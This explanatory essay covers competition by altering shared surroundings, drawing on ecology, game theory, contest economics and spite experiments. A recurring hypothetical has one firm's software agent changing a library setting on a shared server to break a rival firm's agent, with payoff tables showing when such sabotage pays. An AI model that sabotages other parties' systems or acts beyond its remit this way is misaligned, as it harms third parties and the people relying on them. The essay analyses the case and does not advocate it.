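# Competition through a shared environment: how rival agents disrupt one another, and how common dependencies shape the conflict

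## What does it mean to fight a rival through the environment?

In competition through a shared environment, one party harms a rival by altering the surroundings they both use instead of attacking the rival directly. A plant competes this way when its roots release a growth inhibitor into soil it shares with its neighbours. Programs on the same computer can do the same, because they share its memory, files and settings. Biologists, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied this kind of competition, but their terms only partly overlap.

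Take two firms that rent room on the same server. Each runs a software agent there, meaning a program that pursues a goal and picks its own steps toward it, and the two agents sell the same service to the same customers. Both call on a common library of code, and a setting on the server fixes which version of that library loads. One night firm A's agent switches the setting to a newer version. A's agent carries on as before, while B's agent, which only runs on the old version, starts to fail. (Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* describes a test not far from this, in which three copies of one model had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages.)

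B's owner sees a drop in sales, which could have several causes. A's agent might have killed B's process or deleted B's files, which would be a direct attack, one that damages the rival itself. It might have run so many jobs that B's agent had to queue for processor time. Ecologists would call this exploitation competition, harm that arises only because both parties use up the same resource. Interference competition is harm by any means other than use, such as toxins, blocking or sabotage. Switching the library version to break B's agent is interference. It is also an environmental attack, a change an agent makes to shared surroundings that lowers a rival's performance or survival. Finally, A's agent may have needed the new version for its own work, in which case B's trouble is a by-product.

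### Using things up and getting in the way

Ecologists distinguish exploitation from interference by what connects the rivals. *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition* (Gorter, Tabares-Mafla and colleagues, 2021) describes exploitation as interaction solely through the depleted resource, and interference as interaction through antagonistic traits such as toxic chemicals, overgrowth or aggression. It calls interference "direct", which covers more than a direct attack in the sense above. *Physical evidence of direct antagonistic interactions between trematodes in the host gut* reports parasitic flatworms attacking members of their own species, which is interference with nothing between the rivals. Releasing a toxin is also interference, but the toxin has to cross water or soil first, and anything living there, including the producer, may be exposed to it. That exposure accounts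 for much of what makes environmental attack a separate problem.

Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst (2016) point out another difference in *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density*: exploitation depends on how much of the resource there is, while interference may not. In practice, more processors would end B's wait in the queue, but no extra hardware would fix the wrong library version.

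Counting a competitor's losses does not show whether exploitation or interference caused them. *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function* compared two single-celled ciliates, *Paramecium* and *Colpidium*, and found that its measures of competition disagreed. It suggests that this is because the standard competition coefficients, which express how strongly one species holds back another's growth, combine exploitation and interference. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary what the competitors can do to each other. *Factor in Fear* did this with spadefoot toad tadpoles. The tadpoles under study grew worse than their carnivorous competitors when both exploitation and direct interference were possible, and the other treatments did not differ in their effects.

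Plants that use allelopathy, the release of chemicals that suppress neighbouring plants, can also gain resources by it, since a plant that stunts its neighbour's roots gets more of the water. *Chemically Mediated Plant–Plant Interactions*, a review by Kong, Li and colleagues (2024), cites a meta-analysis of 384 studies in which allelopathy cut plant performance by 25% on average, with wide variation. The review still concludes that nobody can realistically separate allelopathy from resource competition.

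### Changing oneself, and needing the same thing

An altered environment harms only the agents it does not suit, so much depends on self-modification, which is any change that an agent makes, learns or evolves in itself. The most important changes here let an agent tolerate or exploit its altered surroundings. For example, Kong and colleagues report that one victim, the native rush *Juncus pallidus*, may have evolved tolerance to chemicals from an invading thistle, *Cynara cardunculus*. B's agent could similarly rewrite its code for the new library.

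Immunity is an attacker's protection from the damage its own attack causes. A's agent was immune because its code already ran on the new version. Eucalyptus trees seem to lack this protection. Chemicals from their litter and roots build up in plantation soil, and Kong and colleagues rank this self-poisoning above resource competition as a cause of poor growth in replanted stands.

A shared dependency is a resource, system or condition that all the competitors need to function. *Multiagent Framework*, a textbook section on systems with several agents, gives the example of two neighbouring shops that compete for customers but both want the street clean and inviting. A shopkeeper who dirties the pavement to hurt the shop next door also dirties the way to his own. On the server, the operating system is a shared dependency in this strong sense. The library is a shared dependency only in a loose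 sense, because the agents need different versions of it.

### The stochastic game

Game theory has a standard model for situations in which players' actions change the circumstances they face later. Shapley introduced it in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game in their retrospective, also titled *Stochastic games* (2015). As Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe it, the game is in one of a finite number of states at each stage, and every player chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state.

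In the notation of Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, s is the current state and a = (a₁, …, aₘ) is the joint action, one entry per agent. Agent i receives the payoff rᵢ(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 says how much a payoff one step later counts against the same payoff now. If Vᵢ(s′) stands for everything agent i can expect from state s′ onward, then the worth of a joint action to agent i is

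rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′),

with the sum running over all possible next states. The first term is what the action brings now. The second is what it brings by changing the situation.

An environmental attack is an action an agent chooses for its effect on the second term, because the next state leaves the rival with worse payoffs or fewer options. In Kalogiannis's (2021) notes on Shapley's paper, the moves open to each player depend on the state, so an attack can either remove one of the rival's moves or make it less rewarding.

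Environmental attack is easier to distinguish from the other categories if the state is split into the shared surroundings, A's condition and B's condition. A direct attack by A changes B's condition, self-modification changes A's condition, and an environmental attack harms B by changing the surroundings. This use of "environment" is narrower than in *Multiagent Framework*, where an agent's environment consists of nature and the other agents.

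In a hypothetical version of the server example, the two terms can have opposite effects. Suppose A's agent gets less work done in the hour it makes the switch, B's agent can neither undo the change nor adapt to it, and some of B's customers then move to A.

| Situation on the server | A earns per hour | B earns per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Old version, during the hour of the switch | 3 | 5 |
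| New version | 6 | 1 |

With γ at 0.9, leaving the setting alone is worth 50 to A. Switching is worth 3 now plus 0.9 × 60 later, or 57, and it reduces B's total from 50 to 14. An agent that considered only the current hour would never switch. Switching is better for A only if γ is above two thirds.

Now suppose A is only partly immune and earns 4 an hour under the new version. Switching is then worth 39 to A, which is 11 less than doing nothing, and B still loses 36. Switching anyway would be spite, behaviour that lowers the actor's own payoff as well as the victim's. It makes sense only for an agent that cares about relative payoff, meaning its payoff compared with its rivals'. On that measure, A has moved from level with B to 25 ahead. Suppose also that a customer will give a large contract to whichever agent is ahead at the end of the year. Once the contract is included in A's payoff,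 switching may no longer be spite, so whether an act is spiteful can depend on the period over which payoffs are counted.

Shapley's original game could not represent spite or damage to a shared dependency. As Kalogiannis describes it, the game had two players, and whatever one won the other lost, so no outcome could be bad for both. Giving each agent a separate payoff removes this restriction. Farina credits Fink and Takahashi, both in 1964, with proving that every such game with finitely many states, actions and players has an equilibrium in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state. But equilibrium means only that no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone, and this can be true even when every agent wrecks the environment at the first opportunity.

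The model also precisely defines environmental feedback, the loop in which actions change the environment and the changed environment alters which actions are most rewarding. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* studies a very small example with two players and two states. In each state they play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Cooperation yields more in one state than in the other. Under one of the study's transition rules, the players are in this richer state next round only if both cooperated in the current round.

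### Niche construction, and how much it covers

Biologists use a wider term, niche construction, for what organisms do to their surroundings. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines it as the process by which organisms actively modify their own and each other's evolutionary niches, where a niche is the sum of the selection pressures a population faces. Examples include nests, burrows and the shade under a tree.

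Researchers disagree about how much else should count as niche construction. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) is a joint appraisal by one advocate, Laland, and four sceptics. All five accept that the definition covers every change an organism makes to the world, over any length of time. It therefore includes the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal and the changes a carcass causes as it rots. The advocates want the definition to be that broad because activities that look trivial can have large effects. Desert snails that eat lichens growing inside rock produce soil that supports an ecosystem, and seabird droppings have turned island shrub into grassland. The sceptics answer that a term for everything organisms do cannot also name a process that biology has neglected.

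They also disagree about what niche construction explains. Dairy farming changed what people ate, and gene variants for digesting milk sugar in adulthood then spread among dairying peoples. Sceptics see this as natural selection following a change in the environment, no different in kind from selection after a change in climate. Advocates reply that climate does not respond to the population it acts on, whereas farming and the genes fed back on each other. The study of rivalry does not require settling this disagreement, since both sides agree that organisms alter the selection they and others face.

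The breadth of the term is more of a problem, because if every exhaled breath is niche construction, then every competitor is always doing it to every other. Laland and colleagues relay two tests that narrow the term: the organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, and the modification must influence selection on some recipient. They leave researchers to judge what counts as "significantly". *Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026), a review of microbial communities, defines the term more tightly in its glossary, requiring the modification to change the conditions of the niche. Its example is a biofilm that shields an oxygen-sensitive microbe.

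For competing agents, niche construction can be defined similarly, as changes that organisms or agents make to the conditions under which they and others are selected. Selection may mean survival and reproduction or, for software, a training procedure that strengthens some behaviours over others, or an owner's decision about which program to keep running. This definition excludes the warm air around a mouse but includes a library version that determines which of two agents keeps its customers. Environmental attacks are mostly niche construction of the kind that leaves a rival worse off, though a blockage that lasts a minute and doesn't change anyone's prospects would be an attack without being niche construction.

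### Why damage and attack look alike from outside

The same table could also describe a case in which A earns 6 under the new version because the new library is faster, and gains none of B's customers. A's best choice would be the same, and the server's log would show the same command at the same time. B's owner could not tell from the complete log and both firms' full accounts whether B's agent was a target or a bystander.

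The two explanations predict different behavior only when B is absent. On a server without B, an agent that wanted speed would still switch, while one that wanted B's customers would have no reason to. Gorter and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment with a toxin-producing bacterium. After ten rounds of growth without a rival, it had become less able to inhibit other strains. With a rival present, that ability rose against one strain, held steady against another and fell against the third. So the toxin does look like a trait that is worth producing only when there is a rival, though the presence of a rival didn't guarantee that it was.

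Another approach is to check whether the harmful behaviour changes when a rival is present. Wheat makes a compound called DIMBOA that suppresses weeds. Kong and colleagues review tests in which wheat was grown with 100 other plant species. Wheat made significantly more DIMBOA beside 38 of them when the mixture was five to five, and beside 70 when it was five to eight. That looks like a response to competitors, but DIMBOA also works against pathogens and plant-eating animals, so finding it in the soil is poor evidence that plants are fighting each other.

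Laland and colleagues describe evolutionary models in which a by-product that alters the environment spreads by hitchhiking on other traits that the altered environment favours. A harmful trait can therefore become universal in a population even if selection never favoured the harm itself.

Software agents are easier to study than wheat in one respect, because an operator can run a copy of A's agent on an identical server without B and see whether it still changes the setting. If it does, that doesn't fully settle whether the change was also aimed at B, since an agent can pursue both the speed and the customers.

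## When does it pay to damage what a rival relies on?

In the server example, firm B was firm A's only competitor, so customers who left B could only go to A. If eight more firms had sold the same service, most of those customers would have gone to them instead. A would have paid for the attack and taken the blame if anyone traced it, while the other eight took most of the benefit.

Economists study this problem in the theory of contests, situations in which people spend resources to win a prize and can't recover them, win or lose. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews research on sabotage, meaning deliberate acts that use up some of the saboteur's own resources to damage a rival's performance. Its examples range from fouls in football to retreating troops who burn crops so that the advancing enemy finds no supplies. Burning the crops is an environmental attack, and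 the retreating army is immune to it because it is leaving the area.

In the basic model, each contestant decides how much to spend on effort, which improves its own performance, and how much on sabotage. Its expected payoff is

L + p · (W − L) − c,

where W is the winner's prize, L is what each loser gets, p is the contestant's chance of winning and c is the total cost of its effort and sabotage. More sabotage is worthwhile as long as the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the prizes, exceeds the extra cost. The gap stays the same whatever the contestants destroy, so the model leaves out damage that also shrinks the prize.

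### Removing one rival or all of them

Suppose n equally strong competitors want a prize of 100, and the losers get nothing. Each has a chance of 1/n, which is worth 100/n. An attacker who removes one rival then has a chance of 1/(n − 1), so the attack brings in

100/(n − 1) − 100/n = 100/(n(n − 1)).

Every bystander left in the contest gains exactly as much as the attacker. If the attack instead disables everyone except the attacker, who is immune, the attacker is certain to win and gains 100(n − 1)/n.

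| Competitors | Value of the contest to each before the attack | Attacker's gain from removing one rival | Each bystander's gain from that removal | Immune attacker's gain from disabling everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | (no bystanders) | 50 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90 |

This calculation is illustrative and ignores the resources an attack uses. With ten competitors, the victim loses 10 and the eight bystanders collect 8.9 of it. If either attack uses up 5, removing one rival yields a net gain only when there are four competitors or fewer, while disabling everyone else still yields a net gain of 85 when there are ten. More competitors therefore make targeted sabotage less worthwhile, but make area-wide damage more worthwhile for an agent immune to it.

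The two attacks differ only in how many competitors remain afterwards. If k of the original n remain, including the attacker, each of them gains 100/k − 100/n. When five of ten competitors are immune, each of the five gains 10, whereas an attacker who was the only immune competitor would gain 90. Immunity is therefore worth most to an attacker when few others have it. Competitors that the attack cannot reach also count towards k. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a model by Chen in which a firm reduces sabotage among employees competing for a promotion by also considering outsiders, whom the employees cannot sabotage.

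In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) argues that sabotage in lobbying is a "small number" phenomenon because it has a positive externality, meaning that it also benefits bystanders who did not carry it out. As Chowdhury and Gürtler explain, extra effort improves a contestant's position against every opponent, while sabotage improves it only against the opponent who is damaged, so effort becomes relatively more attractive as the number of opponents grows. They also report simulations by Amegashie in which players in large contests spend nothing on sabotage.

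There is little evidence on whether people behave this way. In a 2008 laboratory tournament, the economists Harbring and Irlenbusch found that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage. But each act of sabotage in their experiment reduced every opponent's output, so there were no bystanders to benefit and Konrad's argument did not apply. The experiment is closer to a test of area-wide damage, and it supports only half of the lesson from the table, since a larger field did not discourage sabotage but did not encourage it either.

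### Who counts as a competitor

Real competitors are rarely equal, so a targeted attack can be worthwhile even when there are many of them. Suppose there are still ten competitors, but the attacker and one strong rival each have a 45% chance of winning, and the other eight share the remaining 10%. If the attacker removes the strong rival and everyone else's chances grow in proportion, the attacker's chance rises to about 82%. That is a gain of about 37 percentage points, compared with 1.1 when all ten are equal. The gain depends on how many competitors have a serious chance of winning, rather than on the total number.

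Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, found this pattern in ten years of data from Threadless, an online community whose members submit contest entries and rate each other's. The data included more than 38 million ratings by 75,000 people. Less skilled members promoted their own entries but did not sabotage others. As members became more skilled, they shifted to marking down their closest competitors, and they were lenient towards people who did not threaten their chances. Members did not enter every contest, so Riedl and colleagues could compare how people rated when they were competing and when they had nothing to win. They also used changes in the rating rules and incentives to rule out other explanations.

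Chowdhury and Gürtler report similar results from other settings. In judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters more often used defensive tactics that researchers class as sabotage, especially against higher-ranked opponents. Bumping and blocking are more common in British horse races that even out the chances by making better horses carry extra weight. In experiments with three contestants, whoever was ahead going into the last round was sabotaged most, and expecting this made people work less hard early on. In some theoretical models, the most talented people stay out of such contests.

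### Smaller prizes and the risk of retaliation

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, asked why personnel managers favour narrow pay differences even though these might annoy the best workers. He argues that when pay depends on how workers compare with each other, narrower differences reduce uncooperative behaviour that hurts the firm. In the formula above, narrower differences mean a smaller W − L. If this prize falls from 100 to 50, removing the only rival brings in 25 instead of 50. But honest effort also brings in less, so people work less hard.

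Experiments by Harbring and Irlenbusch, and others reviewed by Chowdhury and Gürtler, confirm that people sabotage more when the gap between prizes is larger. Harbring and Irlenbusch also found in 2005 that low prizes led to more sabotage if the organiser had chosen them than if they were part of the set-up. Apparently some of the sabotage was aimed at the organiser, who lost output when contestants damaged each other. Outside the laboratory, when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams responded by fielding more attackers and more defenders, and they committed more fouls.

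The size of the prize matters, but so does how strongly the outcome of a contest responds to effort. Beviá and Corchón (2024) point out in *Contests* that a strong response can also create a strong incentive for sabotage. The trade-off is that making a contest more meritocratic makes it more tempting to bring down a rival's performance.

In laboratory contests, people retaliated against those who sabotaged them, and the threat of retaliation deterred some from starting. The threat only works if victims know who sabotaged them and will meet the saboteur again. A changed setting on a shared server may look like routine maintenance, so whoever changed it has less to fear from retaliation than a footballer who commits a foul in front of a referee. Lazear also suggested keeping contestants physically apart, which for firms sharing a server would mean giving each its own machine.

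### Raising everyone's costs

An attacker can gain from damage that disables no one, even if the attacker suffers some of it too. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways to push competitors out of a market. One is predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to reduce its rivals' revenue but also reduces its own. The other is to raise the rivals' operating costs.

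This can work even when the firm's own costs go up. Suppose that many small firms make a product for 10 a unit, and competition keeps the price at 10. A large firm makes it for 8 and sells 100 units a day, earning 200. The large firm then lobbies for a regulation that adds 3 to the small firms' unit costs and 1 to its own. The price rises to 13, because the small firms can't sell for less. Even if the large firm's sales drop to 80 units, it earns 4 on each, or 320 in total. In general, the large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own unit cost, and by enough to make up for lost sales. The gain comes largely from customers, who pay 3 more for each unit, whereas the attacker's gain in the contest came from its victims' chances of winning.

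A later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987), lists advantages of this approach over predatory pricing. The threat is credible, the victim need not leave the market, and the attacker need not have market power in the classical sense. One strategy it analyses is "overbuying", in which a firm buys more of an input than it otherwise would. If this drives up the price, rivals pay more for the input too. Overbuying is hard to classify as either exploitation or interference, because the harm comes from use of a common resource, but the firm uses more of it than it would if it had no rivals.

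Albornoz and Parravano (2009), in *Coevolution of competing systems*, modelled a more literal version of the same idea, using rival drug-selling gangs as an example. Groups compete for a limited resource and can release inhibitors, which block any unit that takes them up, including the attacker's own. Units that work in teams collect the resource more efficiently, but a single inhibitor stops the whole team, so a loosely organised group loses less from inhibitors than a well-organised one.

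Whether aggression helped the loose group depended on how much of the resource was coming in. In one worked case, with supply measured on the model's own scale, aggression raised the attacker's output only when supply was above 0.62, and the attacker overtook its better-organised rival only above 0.74. Below 0.53, the rival produced more than it would have without the attack. Presumably, blocking part of a group does little harm when that group has idle units. Albornoz and Parravano then let the groups' strategies evolve. Aggression was irrelevant under the most extreme scarcity, when supply was below a tenth of the amount that would keep every unit busy. It was frequent between a tenth and a third, and became rarer again above a half.

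### When harm is worth a loss

In a narrow range of that worked case, from 0.59 to 0.62, aggression lowers the output of both groups, but the rival's by a larger proportion. The attack is spiteful in this range because it leaves the attacker worse off in absolute terms but better off relative to the rival.

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection could favour behaviour like this. As Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, sets it out, selection favours a social behaviour when

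R · B > C,

where C is the cost to the actor's own reproduction, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is the genetic relatedness between them. This condition is best known as an explanation of altruism, such as an animal's sacrifices for its relatives. With spite, B is negative because the recipient suffers. The left side can then exceed a positive cost only if R is negative as well.

Negative relatedness sounds impossible if R is the fraction of genes that two individuals share. Gardner explains that R is really a comparison. It is positive if the recipient carries the actor's genes more often than the population does on average, and negative if it carries them less often. Harming an individual with negative R makes the actor's genes more common. Averaged over the whole population, including the actor, relatedness has to be zero. In a population of N individuals, where the actor does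 not distinguish relatives from others, this gives

1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · R = 0, and therefore R = −1/(N − 1).

R is −1 in a population of two but −0.11 in a population of ten, where selection favors spite only if it harms the victim more than nine times as much as it harms the actor. This is why Hamilton expected spite only in tiny populations.

The fraction 1/(N − 1) also appears in the contest for the prize of 100, where the victim lost 100/n and the attacker received 1/(n − 1) of that loss. In both cases, harm to one individual helps all its competitors equally, and the actor is only one of them.

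*Spite and the scale of competition* (Gardner and West, 2004) argues that spite is less restricted than Hamilton thought, because local competition favours it. The effect depends on how many individuals compete with each other, which may be far fewer than the whole population. Suppose four animals in a group would each have 10 offspring, and one gives up 1 of its own to deprive another of 6. The group then has 9, 4, 10 and 10. If the young compete only with each other for a fixed number of places, the spiteful animal's share rises from 25% to 27%. But if they disperse and compete with the young of thousands of other groups, the spiteful animal loses out, because it has 9 offspring competing where an average parent has 10.

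Most cases lie somewhere in between. If q is the fraction of competition that is local, and the costs and harms are small, then Gardner and West's way of measuring fitness implies that spite pays in a group of N unrelated individuals when

harm > cost × (N/q − 1).

In a group of four, an attack benefits the attacker only if the harm to rivals is more than three times the attacker's own loss when all competition is local, and more than seven times when half of it is. This threshold grows without limit as the local share of competition approaches zero.

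Boyd, according to Gardner, objects that this is selfishness rather than spite, because the actor benefits if harming a neighbour reduces the competition. Gardner replies that R, when measured against the average competitor, already includes this benefit, so it shouldn't be counted again as a gain to the actor. The two sides agree about which behaviours will spread, but not about whether a gain from weaker competition belongs in the actor's payoff. Similarly, the server example could be spiteful or not depending on whether the year-end contract counted.

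Selection favours spite more easily if the actor can spare its relatives. A toxin can do this without being aimed, because it can spread everywhere and harm only those that lack immunity. If an actor has almost no relatives in the group, harming the others does little for its genes, and if the whole group is related, it has no unrelated rivals to harm. Spite should therefore be most common at intermediate levels of relatedness. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) tested this with bacteria. Spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it was global, and better at intermediate relatedness than at high relatedness, as the theory predicted.

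### Do people pay to destroy?

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested whether people would pay to harm others when there was no prize for coming first. According to Reason (2002), groups of four started with nearly equal amounts of money and played a computerised gambling game in which two of them openly received extra cash. Players could then give up some of their own money to "burn" each other's. According to innovations report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, players had about 10 pounds, and sometimes much more, after the betting stage, and burning cost at most 25 pence per pound destroyed.

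In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, most subjects burned at least some of the others' money. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, puts the proportion at two thirds, and the columnist Martin (2007) reports that the players burned half of all earnings. When burning became more expensive, the amount burned usually fell by a smaller proportion than the price rose. Richer players lost more to burning. Many burners, especially those who had done badly, cared whether the victim deserved the money.

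Burning never increased anyone's cash, so players who burned were spiteful in the sense used here. But it could improve their relative position. If four players each have 10 pounds and one pays 25 pence to destroy a pound of someone else's, the burner's share of the group's money rises from 25% to 25.2%. The harm was four times the cost, and in a group this small it only had to be more than three times the cost to raise the burner's share.

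Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports another version of the experiment, in which only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect. The other players' decisions could not harm that player, so nobody had reason to burn money in revenge. Almost half of the subjects still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. Those figures are lower than in the original experiment, so some of the burning there may have been defensive, though differences in design could also explain the gap.

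A common objection to these games is that they invite destruction, because people given a button for burning money may assume that the experimenter wants them to press it. In an exchange at Econlib, one person said he would be more impressed if subjects spontaneously tried to hurt others. Another replied that public goods experiments, in which players choose how much money to put into a pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally, are full of such behaviour. That reply isn't very convincing, because players keep the money they hold back, so greed would explain their behaviour just as well.

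A better reply is that the richest players lost the most. The invitation to burn money does not explain this, since subjects who merely wanted to please the experimenter could have burned anyone's. Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval in which subjects did a real task for a fixed wage. In one version, they learned how they ranked and could pay to damage other people's results. Some did, although rank earned them nothing, and the subjects as a group worked less hard than those who saw their rank but could not sabotage.

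The objection still partly applies there, because the experimenters still offered sabotage as an option. It does not apply to the footballers or the Threadless members, who found ways to damage their rivals without a researcher suggesting it. But they had something to win, so the evidence that people will damage rivals for gain is much stronger than the evidence that they will do it at a loss.

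## How do attackers survive the damage they cause?

An attacker that stays where it is, unlike an army that burns crops as it retreats, needs protection from its own damage, and it usually gets this by modifying itself. The change to the surroundings and the change to the attacker work only together. A bacterium that released a lethal toxin without carrying an antidote would poison its own offspring. Carrying the antidote where there was no toxin would use resources without any benefit.

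### A toxin and its antidote

Bacteriocins are protein toxins that kill close relatives of the bacteria that make them. Almost every known lineage of bacteria makes at least one, according to *Plastic responses to competition* (Bhattacharya, Pak and Bashey, 2018). The best-studied bacteriocins are the colicins of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. A colicin producer carries three relevant genes on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from its chromosome. One codes for the toxin, one for a protein that makes the cell immune to that toxin, and one for a protein that bursts the cell under stress, releasing the toxin.

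A cell bursts when it releases colicin, so it dies even if it has the antidote. But only a small fraction of the producers burst, and the antidote protects the rest, so the strain survives. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* describes toxin production and immunity as tightly linked traits. Daughter cells inherit both, so the toxin mostly harms bacteria unrelated to the producer.

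Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that making bacteriocins often reduces the producer's fitness more than killing competitors directly increases it. Whether the strain benefits overall depends on which bacteria get the food and space left by the dead cells.

### Why rare producers fail in a stirred flask

Chao and Levin (1981), in *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria*, let colicin producers compete with sensitive *E. coli* in two habitats. In liquid culture, the producers had an advantage only when they made up more than about 2% of the population. In soft agar, a jelly in which cells stay put and grow into colonies, they had an advantage from starting frequencies as low as one in a million. (*The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution* gives different figures for the same experiment, 10% in liquid and 0.1% on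 agar, but the same contrast.)

A model by Durrett and Levin (1997), in *Allelopathy in Spatially Distributed Populations*, accounts for the difference. (This is Simon Levin, not the Levin of the agar experiment.) Suppose first that the population is well mixed. Producers occupy a share p of the available space, sensitive cells occupy a share s, and e is the share left empty. Then

rate of change of p = b₁pe − d₁p

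rate of change of s = b₂se − d₂s − γps

where b₁ and b₂ are the strains' birth rates, d₁ and d₂ are their natural death rates, and γ measures how deadly the toxin is. The toxin appears only in the equation for the sensitive strain. Producers gain nothing from a killing as such. They gain from the space it empties, and sensitive cells can grow into that space too.

Durrett and Levin's example sets the producers' birth rate (b₁) at 3, the sensitive cells' birth rate (b₂) at 4, both natural death rates at 1 and the toxin's killing strength (γ) at 3. Sensitive cells on their own leave a quarter of the space empty, but producers need a third of it empty to maintain their numbers. Their toxin clears that much only once they occupy a ninth of the space, which makes them about one cell in six. A much smaller group of producers kills some of its rivals but then dies out, because the surviving rivals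 multiply faster. Those survivors are in the same position as the bystanders in a contest.

Durrett and Levin then put the same two strains on a grid, where each cell interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. A sensitive cell with one producer next to it has a death rate of 1 + 3 × ¼, or 1.75, however rare producers are elsewhere, compared with 1.03 in a mixed population where producers occupy 1% of the space. When producers started on 1% of the grid, they formed clumps that grew and merged, and they eliminated the sensitive strain by about time 2,000. But when Durrett and Levin lowered the toxin's strength, γ, from 3 to 1, the sensitive strain won even from a low starting density. On a grid, producers can therefore win from a small starting population, but only if their toxin is strong enough to make up for their slower growth.

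Too much spatial structure can protect the victims, because the toxin kills only along the borders when each strain keeps to its own territory. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* reports that experiments on large spatial scales have confirmed this. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions in Escherichia coli* finds that producers also lose some of their advantage at low density, probably because they meet fewer rivals. An attacker therefore seems to do best in a clump of its own kind with plenty of sensitive cells within reach.

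### A strain with only the protection

A strain that can resist a toxin without making it can benefit from the attack without the burden of producing the toxin. Sensitive *E. coli* occasionally mutate to resist colicin, most often by altering the membrane proteins that let the toxin in. The same proteins take up nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. In some cases they still grow faster than producers, which carry the plasmid. The three strains then compete as in rock, paper, scissors: producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers.

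In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested what happens when all three strains live together. Over a day in liquid culture, their resistant strain doubled 0.59 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as often as the producer. The biologists then grew mixed communities for a week, or about 66 generations, in three environments. The first was a shaken flask. The second was an agar plate. Each day they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample and kept each patch of bacteria in its place. The third was the same kind of plate, but they pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

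All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates. Photographs show resistant patches advancing into producers, and producers into sensitive cells. In the flask and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive strain and the producer both fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. Scrambling the plates was enough to produce this result, so the liquid itself was not the cause.

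In the biologists' computer simulation, producers lose when everything mixes. They quickly wipe out the sensitive cells, the only competitors that could outgrow the resistant strain, and the resistant strain then outgrows the producers. On an undisturbed plate, any strain that gains ground locally soon loses it to another, so none takes over everywhere. The experiment lasted only a week, too short to prove that the strains can coexist permanently. The biologists stopped it then because many new resistant mutants had arisen from the sensitive strain and might have changed the outcome.

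Durrett and Levin had earlier simulated a less extreme version, with a "cheater" that was immune to colicin but made only a weak dose of it. In the mixed version of their model one strain always won, but on the grid all three strains were still present at time 50,000. After an initial adjustment, none fell below 15 to 20%.

Plants that use allelopathy can't move away from the toxins they release. Carvalho, Mota and Martins (2023), in *Landscapes of Biochemical Warfare*, modelled this competition on a grid in which each square could stand for the soil around one plant's roots. All the species survived when toxins spread slowly, but fast-spreading toxins often caused extinctions. Equally armed species usually coexisted if they poisoned each other in a circle. In other patterns, species often died out unless the toxins hardly spread at all. In all these simulations, each species is completely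 immune to its own toxin, which is not true of every plant.

### Locking up iron

An attacker can also deprive rivals of a resource they need. Microbes need iron, which is often scarce in a form they can absorb. Many release siderophores, small molecules that bind iron, and then take the loaded siderophores back in through a matching receptor. The bound iron remains in the environment, but microbes without a suitable receptor can't use it. The receptor protects the attacker from the shortage it creates, as the immunity gene protects a colicin producer from its own toxin.

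Biologists have often treated siderophores as a form of cooperation, because neighbours with the same receptor can use them without making any. In *The evolution of siderophore production as a competitive trait*, Niehus, Picot and colleagues (2017) argue that this view neglects how specific the receptors are. They modelled evolution with siderophores that competing strains could share and with private ones that only the producer's strain could use. In the presence of a competitor, strains evolved to make less of a shared siderophore, as expected if the competitor benefits without contributing, but more of a private one. They also found signs in published experiments that some bacteria increase production in response to competition.

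Two siderophores in the same water compete for the same iron. If each molecule binds one iron atom, the ratio of the iron held by type A to the iron held by type B is

(K_A × A) / (K_B × B),

where K is how strongly each type binds iron and A and B are the concentrations of unbound siderophore. A siderophore that binds ten times as strongly therefore holds as much iron as ten times the amount of its competitor. As *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads* points out, this could favour both higher production and stronger binding. If it does so on both sides, the result is an arms race, which might explain why enterobactin, one of the strongest siderophores, has a binding constant of about 10⁵² per unit of molar concentration.

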